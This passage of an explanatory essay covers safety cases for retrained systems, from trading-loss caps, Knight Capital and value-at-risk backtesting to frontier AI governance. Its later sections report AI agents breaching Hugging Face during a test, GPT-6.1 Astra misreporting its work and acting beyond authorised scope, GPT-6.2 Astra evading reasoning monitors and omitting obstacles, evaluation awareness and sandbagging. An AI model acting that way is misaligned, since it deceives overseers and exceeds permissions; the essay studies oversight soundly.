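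The formula contains no error rate because it assumes that every order is wrong. It therefore holds for any version, including one that nobody has tested. The firm can tighten the bound with a separate program that blocks all further orders once the trading program has traded $10 million, until a person lifts the block. The faulty program would reach that limit in 20 seconds and lose at most $100,000, even if nobody noticed for a day. If retraining raised the share of bad orders from 1 to 5 percent, the expected loss might rise fivefold, but it could not exceed $100,000.

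The cap has to apply to the total value traded. A limit on the position held at any moment doesn't stop a program from repeatedly buying and selling the same shares. If it loses 0.05 percent of the value of each order, the program in the example loses $250 a second, or $675,000 in 45 minutes, while holding almost nothing. The firm also has to add up the limits across programs, because 50 programs with a $10 million limit each can together buy $500 million of the same share.

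*D* is the least certain term, since a faulty program that trades in large enough volume moves prices against itself. A tight limit sometimes blocks legitimate trading on busy days, which gives firms a reason to set it too high. A limit of $1 billion would cap the loss at $10 million, which may still be too much for a small firm.

### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) sets out the US Securities and Exchange Commission's findings, which Knight neither admitted nor denied.

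Knight had updated its order router, a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The update added code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that started that day. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting in each order, that had once switched on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but never deleted it. The technicians meant to replace Power Peg with the new code on all eight servers, but one technician missed a server, so the flag still switched on Power Peg there.

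Power Peg originally stopped sending orders once it had filled the customer's order. In 2005, Knight moved the part that counted the filled shares and did not retest Power Peg, so this time it did not stop. In response to 212 customer orders, the router made 4 million trades in 397 million shares. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold short another $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

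Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check the installation. It had installed the code on a few servers at a time from 27 July, but the orders that used the flag did not arrive until 1 August, so the staged release tested very little. From 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30.

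Once trading began, engineers tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that had it, which activated Power Peg on those servers too. A rollback is safe only if the old version still works in the current system, and nobody had checked that.

Knight had assigned a $2 million limit to the account that collected the unwanted shares, but no program enforced it. Staff watched the positions on a screen that did not display the limits. The positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so an enforced limit would have stopped the router within about a second. Knight eventually lost about 7 percent of the value of its positions. The same percentage loss on $2 million would be about $140,000, plus losses on any orders already sent.

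The $460 million covers only Knight's losses on the positions, not the effect on other traders, some of whom got worse prices and some better. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10 percent while Knight accounted for over half the trading. SEC (2013) announced a penalty of $12 million in its first case under a rule on brokers' access to markets.

Knight had also had a warning. In October 2011, one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to quote live prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system and added an item to a checklist, but did not ask whether its other systems could send wrong orders.

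### Backtesting value-at-risk

Banks also use models to help determine how much risk their traders may take. The usual measure is *value-at-risk*, the loss that a trading book should exceed on only 1 percent of days. A bank with a value-at-risk of $50 million should expect to lose more than that on two or three of the roughly 250 trading days in a year.

Regulators *backtest* such a model by counting *exceptions*, the days on which the loss was larger than the model's figure. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank capital, puts a model in the green zone if it has zero to four exceptions in 250 days, the amber zone if it has five to nine, and the red zone if it has ten or more (*Internal models approach*). The bank's capital requirement includes a multiplier, which is 1.5 in the green zone, rises to 1.7 at five exceptions, and reaches 2 in the red zone. Supervisors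 may also ban a model in the red zone.

The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* gives the probability of each count of exceptions, assuming that the days are independent. They combine as follows:

| Share of days on which losses really exceed the model's figure | Green | Amber | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (correct model) | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 2% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
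| 3% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 4% | 2.7% | 42.8% | 54.5% |

A correct model leaves the green zone about 11 percent of the time, and a model with twice the intended exception rate stays in it about 44 percent of the time. The Basel Committee decided against a single pass mark because none would make it rare both to reject correct models and to accept inaccurate ones. If supervisors rejected only models with seven or more exceptions, they would reject just 1.4 percent of correct models but accept 37.5 percent of those with three times the intended rate.

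A bank would need about 900 trading days to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubled exception rate with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm. That is more than three and a half years, and a bank that re-estimates its model every quarter would replace it 14 times over that period.

The rules for individual trading desks are looser. A desk loses the right to use its own model if it has more than 12 exceptions in a year at the 1 percent level, or more than 30 at the 2.5 percent level. A desk whose losses exceed the 1 percent figure four times as often as they should would stay within the 12-exception limit about 80 percent of the time.

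The count of exceptions also ignores the size of the losses. A loss one dollar above the value-at-risk counts the same as a loss of ten times the value-at-risk. A backtest can therefore show that a model is wrong about how often large losses happen, but not how much the error could cost.

### When the bank replaces the model

When a bank replaces its model, the exceptions on record come from the old one. Resetting the count with each new model would let the bank leave the red zone by switching models, but keeping the old count would hold the old model's exceptions against the new one.

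The Basel Committee requires a one-year backtesting report before a supervisor approves a model. A bank can produce this report without first running the new model for a year. For each of the past 250 days, it can take the positions it held at the end of the day, calculate the new model's value-at-risk from the data available then, and compare it with the change in the positions' value at the next day's prices. It can also run the old model on the same days for a paired comparison.

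A replay is weaker evidence than a year of new data, though, because the developers know which days went badly. If the old model had seven exceptions, they can adjust the new one until it has only three, just as they could tune a classifier to a test set they had used before. The replay also contains only positions that traders took under the old model's limits. If the new model gives a lower risk estimate for some kind of position, traders can take more of it, and the portfolio will then differ from the one in the test. An assessor could count part of the old model's record towards the new one, as with successive versions of a driverless car, but would first have to justify believing that the new model is no worse.

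The Basel standards include a second test, which gets more information from 250 days because it uses every day's result. The bank compares the daily profit or loss that the risk model calculates for a desk's positions with the figure from the desk's own pricing systems. The desk is in the green zone if the rank correlation between the two series is above 0.80 and the largest gap between their cumulative distributions is below 0.09. If the correlation is below 0.70 or the gap is above 0.12, the desk can't use the model for its capital requirement. The Basel Committee describes this as a test of whether the model's simplifications are material. The test can show that a new model leaves out an important source of profit and loss, but not that the model correctly forecasts how often large losses occur.

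### JPMorgan's new model

JPMorgan's chief investment office, which invested the bank's surplus deposits, held a large portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts that pay out when companies fail to repay their debts. In January 2012, when the office was over its risk limit, the bank replaced the portfolio's value-at-risk model, and the new model's lower figure ended the breach. The new model gave an average of $67 million for the first quarter, about half the $129 million the old one would have given.

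A committee had approved the new model, but the bank never automated the calculations. Staff did them in spreadsheets and copied data from one spreadsheet to another by hand. The bank's task force later found that one formula divided by the sum of two rates instead of by their average, which probably halved the estimated volatility. The reviewers had asked for only limited backtesting and had not compared the two models' results properly.

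If a model reports half the true value-at-risk, and daily results follow a normal distribution, losses will exceed the reported figure on about 12 percent of days, or 31 days in 250. A backtest would catch that well before the end of the year. The two models gave very different values for the same portfolio, so comparing them would have raised doubts on the first day, without any outcome data. The difference alone did not show which model was wrong, since a bank may replace a model because it overstates risk. But the reviewers would have had to find the reason for the difference, and the spreadsheet error was probably part of it.

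The losses followed in the spring, and the press nicknamed the trader behind the positions the "London Whale". On 10 May, JPMorgan disclosed a loss of about $2 billion since the start of the second quarter, according to the SEC, and the loss later grew to nearly $6 billion. The loss was hard to measure because the contracts traded too rarely to have one clear market price. Traders therefore had some freedom in valuing them, and the bank's control on those valuations failed.

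The new model did not make trades, so its share of the loss is hard to determine. Better Markets' *JPMorgan Switches Risk Model Again After Whale Loss* (2013), which reproduces a news report, puts the total above $6.2 billion and says the new formula fuelled it. IBTimes UK's *JP Morgan Earnings* quotes Michael Cavanagh, who led the task force, blaming poor judgement and limits that were "not granular enough" as well as the way the bank had approved and implemented the model. A correct model would still have left the bank with a huge position, but it would have shown the office over its limit for longer.

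By April 2013, JPMorgan was using at least its fourth model for the portfolio since January 2012. At most one of them can have built up its own full-year record of exceptions in those 15 months.

### Two Sigma

Knight and JPMorgan had authorised the changes that went wrong, but at Two Sigma, a hedge fund firm managing more than $60 billion, an employee altered live models without approval.

FX News Group's *SEC charges quantitative model developer with defrauding Two Sigma* describes the SEC's September 2025 complaint against Jian Wu, a Two Sigma employee. The SEC alleges that he secretly manipulated at least 14 models between November 2021 and August 2023 to increase his pay by millions of dollars. Two Sigma used the models to predict how securities would perform. The models had already been through the firm's checks, but many employees could still change their settings, which were stored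 in the firm's database.

Bloomberg Law's *Two Sigma Waited Four Years to Fix Known Flaw, SEC Alleges* (2025) reports that employees noticed the vulnerability years before the firm fixed it. In January 2025, without admitting or denying the allegations, Two Sigma agreed to pay $90 million in penalties, which also covered a breach of a whistleblower protection rule. It had voluntarily repaid $165 million to the affected funds and accounts. To calculate such a repayment, a firm has to estimate what the unaltered models would have traded. This is harder than adding up the losses on unwanted positions, as Knight could.

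A hard limit would have helped little here. If the repayment matches the loss, the accounts lost about $8 million a month, while Knight lost about $10 million a minute. At a firm of Two Sigma's size, a loss of $8 million a month is easy to mistake for ordinary bad luck.

Preventing the change is easier than detecting its effects. When reviewers approve a model, a program can calculate its fingerprint, a short code that changes if any of the model's parameters or settings change. The trading system can then refuse to run a model whose fingerprint doesn't match the approved one. This check also catches honest mistakes, and Knight's eighth server would have failed it.

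### Testing a retrained trading model

Trading firms keep their methods secret, so there is little public evidence on how they validate learned models after retraining. Trade outcomes arrive quickly, but each one is weak evidence of a model's quality, because luck affects a single trade far more than skill does.

Suppose a program makes 10,000 trades a day and earns 50 cents per trade on average, with a standard deviation of $50. If retraining turns the average profit into an average loss of 50 cents, the firm needs about 20,000 trades, or two days, for an 80 percent chance of detecting the change. If retraining cuts the profit by only 10 cents per trade, the firm needs about 2 million trades, or nine months. At 100 trades a day, detecting the same 10-cent drop would take 78 years. These figures assume that trades are independent. Trades on the same day usually aren't, so the real delays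 are longer.

Running the old and new versions on the same past prices gives a paired comparison and takes less time than testing them in live trading. But past prices do not react to the new version's orders, so a replay misses the losses a program causes by moving the market. Choosing the best of many candidates on the same past prices also overstates its performance, as reusing a test set does. If a firm tries 100 worthless variants on one year of prices, the best one will typically show a profit about 2.5 times the standard deviation of a year's results, which would be an outstanding record for a real fund.

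A firm can avoid both problems by letting the new version trade live with a small limit and raising the limit as results come in. The small limit caps the loss from a major fault, which shows up within days, but a small decline in profit may go unnoticed until long after the firm has retrained the model again.

### Rules on changed algorithms

In the United States, SEC Rule 15c3-5, adopted in 2010, applies to brokers with direct access to the markets. These brokers must have controls that block an order before it reaches the market if it would take a customer or the firm over a preset credit or capital limit, if its price or size is out of range, or if it looks like a duplicate. They must review the controls at least once a year, and the chief executive must certify that the controls comply with the rule. Knight's chief executive had certified only that the firm had "processes" to comply,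 and the SEC found this inadequate.

The SEC found that Knight had breached the general duty to manage the risks of market access because it had no adequate procedures for installing new code or handling old code. The provisions the SEC applied do not mention retesting changed software. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* advises other brokers to study the findings, including that Knight lacked a control to halt a system when it behaves abnormally. For banks' own models, the 2026 American guidance, SR 26-2, lets each bank decide when to validate a model again.

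EU law is more explicit about changes. MiFID II, the main law on financial markets, requires trading limits and controls against erroneous orders, and a 2017 regulation known as RTS 6 specifies them, according to A&O Shearman's *ESMA announces intention to publish guidance on algorithmic pre-trade controls*. Firms must test an algorithm before first using it and after every material change. RTS 6 also requires firms to set limits in advance on a new algorithm's orders and positions, in effect requiring a small live trial.

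Neither law settled what "material" meant. In February 2026, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) offered a definition in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, which describes a material change as any modification that may alter an algorithm's behaviour, risk profile or compliance. Firms must timestamp, approve and record all such changes. ESMA says it would be good practice to consider retesting after certain kinds of change, including retraining a machine learning component.

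Read literally, the definition covers almost every retraining, since firms retrain a model to change its behaviour. A firm that retrains every night would then have to test and approve a new version every night, which is practical only if most of the tests are automated. The list is less strict, because firms are only asked to consider retesting. ESMA (2026) also describes the whole briefing as non-binding, so national supervisors can differ on how much testing a nightly update needs.

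ESMA also warns that small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested, like bio-creep in medical software. If each nightly update raises a program's average order size by 0.5 percent, the size doubles in 139 nights.

Much of the briefing concerns limits on orders. According to Deloitte's *Mind the gaps*, ESMA expects firms to apply these limits to all orders and to check cumulative totals, so that nobody can get round a limit by splitting an order. Knight's trades averaged only about 100 shares, so a limit on the size of each order would not have stopped them.

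ESMA also wants firms to distinguish hard blocks, which stop an order, from soft blocks, which a trader can override. The review behind the briefing followed a sudden fall in Nordic share prices in May 2022. British regulators later found that a Citigroup trader in London had meant to sell $58 million of shares but entered an order for $444 billion. Hard blocks stopped $255 billion of it. The trader overrode the warnings on the rest, and an algorithm sold $1.4 billion of shares across Europe before the trader cancelled the order.

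As ESMA interprets the rules, a firm that buys its algorithm from a supplier remains fully responsible for it. The firm needs access to the supplier's test records and must be able to suspend the algorithm without the supplier's consent. A contract that lets the supplier retrain the model without notice would make it very hard for the firm to meet its duty to test material changes.

RTS 6 also requires firms to assess and validate their own systems once a year, and firms should now consider their use of AI when they do so, according to Macfarlanes' *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence ESMA supervisory briefing*. A model retrained after each trading day goes through about 250 versions between reviews, so reviewers will see most versions only as log entries.

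## General-purpose AI models that gain abilities with each version

A trading firm can cap the loss from an untested program because the program can only send orders. A general-purpose AI model has no such limit. People use the same version to draft letters, write software and ask about illnesses, and companies connect it to email, databases and other programs. A safety case has to name a use and a setting, but developers learn about many of the model's uses only after release.

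A retrained sign detector may misread more signs, but its task stays the same. A new language model may also be able to do things that its predecessor couldn't, such as write computer viruses, and its developer finds out by testing the finished model.

Buhl and colleagues want developers to be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. They apply this only to the model's developer, not to companies that build products on it. They also treat deployment as a matter of degree, since a developer can sell access to a model or publish its parameters. Published parameters cannot be recalled, so a safety case for paid access does not cover publication.

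### Arguing that the model is unable

The simplest safety case for such a model is an *inability argument*, which claims that the model can't cause severe harm no matter who uses it or what they ask. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company's account of how it meets AI laws in California and the EU, counts harm as severe if a single incident causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

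To build the argument, testers choose a harm, such as an attack on a power grid, and list the steps an attacker would have to complete. They then test the model on easier tasks that resemble those steps, giving it good tools and instructions. If the model fails an easier version of a step that every route to the harm requires, it presumably can't complete the real step.

This argument needs no assumptions about users, safeguards or the model's own tendencies. It can hold even if the parameters are stolen, as long as the thief doesn't train the model further. But it depends on how hard the testers tried. Suppose a model completes a dangerous step on 1 percent of attempts. Testers who try 50 times have a 60 percent chance of seeing no success, while a user who tries 1,000 times can expect about ten successes.

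Better tools and instructions can also bring out abilities that testers missed, so the argument can fail without any retraining. OpenAI therefore treats the result of one round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do.

A developer can plan for these gains by keeping a margin below the level of ability it considers dangerous. Suppose a model scores 40 percent on a hacking test, the developer considers 60 percent dangerous, and each release adds 8 points. The next three releases will score 48, 56 and 64 percent, so the third will exceed the threshold. If users' tools add another 10 points after release, the second will reach 66 percent while it is already in use. The margin therefore has to cover improvements made by outsiders as well as the developer's own.

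Once a model gains a dangerous ability, more testing can't repair a safety case that claims the model lacks it. OpenAI has reached this point in cybersecurity. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document released with GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in November, rates both models "Critical" for hacking ability. That is the highest level in the *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks. Under that policy, OpenAI doesn't deploy a model that reaches the lower "High" level until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk, and a "Critical" model needs safeguards during development too.

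Developers often can't tell whether a model has reached a dangerous level of capability. OpenAI has sometimes assumed that a model had done so because it couldn't rule this out. Anthropic did the same in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections against misuse for weapons. Under this approach, developers have to show that a model lacks a dangerous capability before they can omit the safeguards, as a safety case should require. If the model turns out to be less capable than feared, some of the safeguards will have been unnecessary.

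### What replaces the inability argument

Joshua Clymer and colleagues proposed a widely used list of arguments in 2024. Besides inability, it contains three that can apply to a model with dangerous abilities. Each depends on something different, so a new version can break each in a different way:

| Argument | Claim | How a new version can break it |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model can't cause severe harm | It gains an ability |
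| Control | Outside measures, such as monitoring and restricted access, would prevent the harm even if the model tried to cause it | It gets better at evading the measures |
| Trustworthiness | The model could cause the harm but will behave as intended | Training changes its behaviour |
| Deference | Trustworthy AI advisers judge the model to be safe | The advisers can't assess the new model |

Anthropic's 2024 sketches of safety cases describe what a full case for a more capable model might look like. Anthropic considered a mathematical guarantee of safety probably infeasible, but thought a case should be clear and checkable, and should ideally put an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe. A complete case could easily run to hundreds of pages.

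A control argument can fail when a new version gets past measures that haven't changed, as with the earlier pedestrian detector and its monitor. GPT-6.2 Astra was better in some tests than its September predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, at evading monitors that read a model's written reasoning, according to the system card quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, an issue of the newsletter *Don't Worry About the Vase*. The developer therefore has to test the measures again with the new version as the attacker.

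Safeguards against human attackers need retesting too. Attackers use *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to make a model answer requests it should refuse. OpenAI ran regression tests to check that GPT-6 Astra resisted jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing. Passing such a test shows that the old jailbreaks still fail, but attackers found them by working against old versions and may find different ones for a new version. OpenAI found that jailbreak resistance got worse with GPT-6.2 and adjusted which high-risk requests the models refuse. Mowshowitz considers this change only a partial fix.

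### Who can stop a training run at OpenAI

OpenAI began describing its own practice as safety cases after several containment failures. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, its AI agents got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and a grader rewards the attempts it judges successful. OpenAI also put its largest planned training run on hold until smaller runs provided more evidence about the model's behaviour.

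On 28 September, OpenAI published guidelines in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The company wants structured safety documents before any of its most advanced reinforcement learning runs continues. Ideally, these would be full safety cases, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and accepts that it will be hard to make the cases as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

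Bu Shuqing, of the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes how a training run's safety case is reviewed. After the training team writes its case, a member of another team writes a dissent, looking for weaknesses and assessing the risk separately. The training team must answer the dissent. The case then goes to the chief scientist, the head of safety, and either the head of research or a vice-president, any of whom can veto the run. If a problem such as a newly found security hole invalidates the case, a plan for pausing all the affected runs takes effect.

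The individual veto is stricter than the procedure in the Preparedness Framework, where a group of OpenAI leaders recommends safeguards for a release and the company's leadership can reject the recommendation. The benefit of having three vetoes depends on how independent the reviewers are. If each would spot a bad safety case 60 percent of the time, independently of the others, at least one would spot it 94 percent of the time. If all three read the same document and miss the same things, the chance stays near 60 percent. The dissent should help because it gives the reviewers a second view of the risk.

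All three reviewers are senior managers who also have an interest in the company's progress. Mowshowitz would add the board and members of the technical staff as reviewers. According to Bu, OpenAI plans to include safety in the performance reviews of the leaders responsible for a run and to open the cases to internal oversight bodies.

The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of the finished model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, posted on 18 November 2026, describes the later stages. A model moves from research to use by the company's own staff and then to the public, and it needs a safety review before each move.

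During training, when OpenAI knows less about how a model behaves, it relies mainly on isolating and monitoring the model. As the model gets broader access, its own behaviour and controls on the product matter more. In the terms of the table, the company begins with a control argument and adds a trustworthiness argument as the model leaves the laboratory. Evidence from the research stage isn't enough to support the case for public release, because the model is no longer isolated from the internet once users connect it to their email.

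### GPT-6.1 Astra

On the day OpenAI published the guidelines, it said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. GPT-6 Astra's system card was less than four weeks old at the time. Maxwell Zeff of the *Wall Street Journal* first reported the decision, in an article that Mowshowitz quotes.

GPT-6.1 Astra was less honest with users than GPT-6 Astra was about what it had and hadn't done. It also did worse on what OpenAI calls scope authorization. It would continue with a task without asking the user's permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*.

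Free Press Journal's *More Deceptive Than Predecessor* notes that the report did not name the two evaluations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests of the same kinds, which examine whether the model deceives users about its programming work, what it does when its search tool is broken, and whether it respects warnings and restrictions. News reports do not link the regression to any of these tests, so outsiders can't tell how large it was or how many cases it is based on.

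GPT-6.1 Astra did improve on what OpenAI calls model laziness, or stopping before a task is complete, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. The gain and the losses may be connected, since a model that learns to push through obstacles may also learn to push through limits its user set. Jain said it remains difficult to get the balance right. An average over all three measures could have shown an improvement, just as a lender's error rate can fall while its losses rise.

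OpenAI said it would look for the cause and use the same base model for more reinforcement learning. Sam Altman, the chief executive, called the decision part of the normal course of business. In November, OpenAI cited GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of holding back a model that needs more time to meet the company's safety standards.

On 17 November, OpenAI published the system card for GPT-6.2, which compares GPT-6.2 Astra with GPT-6 Astra. The new model did about as well on most tests of alignment, meaning how closely a model's behaviour matches what people want from it. But it was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work. This looks like a milder form of one of the faults that had stopped GPT-6.1 Astra.

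OpenAI therefore can't be requiring each version to match its predecessor on every test. Such a rule would be hard to apply anyway, because if two models were equally good and each of 20 independent tests had a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, at least one test would wrongly show a regression 64 percent of the time. But without a published margin, outsiders can't check why one regression stopped a release and another did not. If OpenAI compares its next model with GPT-6.2 Astra, the standard for honest reporting will also be lower, as in bio-creep.

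### When a new version needs a new report

OpenAI chose to report the regression in GPT-6.1 Astra. Laws and company policies also specify when a developer must reassess a model and report it.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with very large amounts of computing power. A developer must publish a report when it deploys a new model of this kind or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Large developers decide for themselves what counts as a substantial modification and explain their criteria in their published frameworks. Under the European Banking Authority's draft, each bank would similarly define what counts as a fundamental change to its own model.

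In the EU, developers of the most capable models can follow the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025. The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they meet their obligations under the AI Act. Developers who sign it send the Commission's AI Office a model report explaining why they consider the risks acceptable, and update the report if something materially undermines that explanation. If the developer itself changes the model, it has to finish the update before releasing the changed version.

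The triggers compare as follows:

| Text | Events that require an update | Regular schedule |
|---|---|---|
| California's law | Deploying a new model or a substantially modified one | Yearly review of the developer's framework |
| EU Code of Practice | Anything that materially undermines the case for accepting the risks | New report every six months for the developer's most capable models, with exceptions |
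| OpenAI's framework, May 2026 | The same, for models under the EU's AI Act | Decision every six months on whether its most capable models need an update |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3 | Deploying a model significantly more capable than those in the last Risk Report | Risk Report every three to six months |

OpenAI gives three examples of events that could require an update: further training that materially changes what a model can do, new uses or connections that materially increase the risk, and a serious incident. It also records in advance the foreseeable conditions that would invalidate its reasons for accepting the risk. This tells staff what to watch for, and the York researchers recommend the same step for sign detectors and speech recognisers. Between full assessments, OpenAI may run lighter tests, for instance when it releases an updated model.

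OpenAI does not consider a six-monthly update necessary if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, if OpenAI plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer". The second exception matters more as releases speed up. A company that always has a better model a few weeks away could skip every six-monthly update. The new model would get its own report, but that report might contain little about an older model that many customers still use.

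The Code lets developers do less work on a new model that is "similarly safe or safer" when compared with one already assessed. Developers make this comparison separately for each kind of risk, such as cyberattacks. The developer must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause that harm. The new model must score no more than negligibly higher than the old one on quick tests of the relevant abilities. The developer must also know of no other difference, such as a change in behaviour or safeguards, that could be expected to raise the risk.

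This is a non-inferiority test with a very small margin, and the Code limits drift by requiring that the older, reference model either went through the full assessment or was on the market before the Code. A developer therefore can't exempt a long chain of models by showing that each resembles the last. But a quick test with few tasks might miss a real gain in ability, and the condition on other differences covers only those the developer knows about. GPT-6.1 Astra might have matched its predecessor's hacking scores and still failed because of its behaviour.

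Under version 3 of its policy, from February 2026, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months that covers its deployed models together. If it deploys a significantly more capable model between reports, it must publish a discussion of how that model changes the analysis, though Anthropic itself decides what counts as significantly more capable. The regular reports cover gradual changes that would never trigger a separate discussion, and the extra requirement keeps a sudden gain in ability from going unaddressed for months.

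Rules that depend on release barely apply to a model the developer holds back. OpenAI's framework covers models it has released and some it uses only internally. The public learned most of what it knows about GPT-6.1 Astra's faults from a newspaper interview, although details of a regression that stopped a release would help other developers.

### Tests that the model recognises

All of these reports depend on tests, and a capable model, unlike a sign detector, may notice that it is being tested. Developers call this *evaluation awareness*. The model might then behave better than it does in ordinary use, or deliberately do worse to hide an ability, which developers call *sandbagging*.

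OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. This weakens the evidence of trustworthiness that a passed test provides. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a new version would misbehave in real use. A well-behaved version always passes the tests, and the tests catch a misbehaving version 95 percent of the time if it doesn't recognise them. If a misbehaving version never recognises the tests, a pass lowers the chance of misbehaviour to about 0.6 percent. If it has an 80 percent chance of recognising them, and behaves well whenever it does, a pass lowers the chance only to about 8.3 percent.

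A model's ability to recognise tests also distorts comparisons between versions. Suppose two versions each misbehave in 3 percent of tests, but never in a test they recognise. If the old version recognises 40 percent of the tests, its real rate of misbehaviour is 3/0.6, or 5 percent. If the new version recognises 70 percent, its real rate is 3/0.3, or 10 percent, so it misbehaves twice as often despite having the same score. Mowshowitz makes this point about GPT-6.2 without the arithmetic, arguing that similar scores on alignment tests mean developers are losing ground.

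Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test, can undermine an inability argument because the argument assumes that the model did its best. That assumption gets weaker as models improve, so the argument may become unreliable before any test shows that its claim is false. OpenAI's framework has three tiers for loss of control. It lists subtly underperforming when instructed to as an example of the lowest tier, and reliably evading detection as part of the second. GPT-6.2's scores fell slightly on some biological tests, and Mowshowitz mentions sandbagging as a worry, though a small drop between versions can easily have other causes.

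Developers can only partly measure how often models recognise tests. OpenAI's guidelines call for developers to track this recognition and set thresholds that block progress. They also call for keeping a model's step-by-step reasoning from automatic graders, so that training doesn't teach the model to hide its thoughts. But the signs of recognition appear mainly in what a model writes, and Mowshowitz notes that GPT-6 Astra was sometimes aware of a test without saying so. Counting a model's remarks about being tested therefore gives only a lower bound on how often it recognises tests.

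More realistic tests are harder for a model to recognise. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI simulated its own staff's use of its coding tool, Codex, to forecast misbehaviour. Records of real use are better still, because there is no test to detect. But they are available only after staff or customers have started using the model, and rare misbehaviour may not appear in them for a long time.

### Whether these documents are safety cases

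David Robinson led the writing of OpenAI's published safety reports until he left in the autumn of 2026. He argued in *The Atlantic* that AI companies should work more like nuclear plants and busy airports, with layers of redundancy and slow, careful planning, according to Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* quotes him as writing that these companies deploy models with "far less redundancy and rigor". He thinks that releasing models and fixing problems as they appear guarantees failures.

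OpenAI's guidelines require documents before training continues, which partly answers Feakins and colleagues' complaint that developers write safety cases at the end, to justify a release. The guidelines still fall far short of the nuclear practice OpenAI names as its model. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has numerical limits on risk, and its own staff review the calculations. OpenAI's framework refers to "acceptable levels" of risk without stating a probability, and the company's own executives decide whether a model meets them.

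The guidelines are also mostly a list of things to do, such as checking training data, monitoring agents and investigating incidents. By Buhl and colleagues' standard, a safety case has to argue for an outcome, so a list of good practices does not qualify. Each practice could support such an argument, but somebody would have to show that it worked for the particular run and that the practices together leave little enough risk. Mowshowitz doubts that following the whole list would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He also worries that listing risks one by one misses those nobody thought of, which is also a gap in probabilistic risk assessment.

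He still thinks OpenAI should do everything on the list. The main defence of the documents is that other people can find mistakes in written reasons. A critic can do little with an announcement that a model was tested, but if the developer claims that "the monitor would catch this", the critic can try to get past the monitor.

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, whose work it describes as complementing its safety cases. One of them, Apollo Research, will assess four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests don't elicit it, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it. Each claim depends on a particular model version or its training, so all four would need to be reassessed after more reinforcement learning.

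The assessors' independence has limits. Apollo will publish two reports, and OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not findings just because they are unfavourable. Apollo can't publish information based only on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it may say when OpenAI declines to confirm something. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of Altman's earlier promise to give evaluators the same access as employees.

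Six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months. GPT-6.2 Astra came out about eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra, and if OpenAI's next model follows as quickly, it will be released before they finish.
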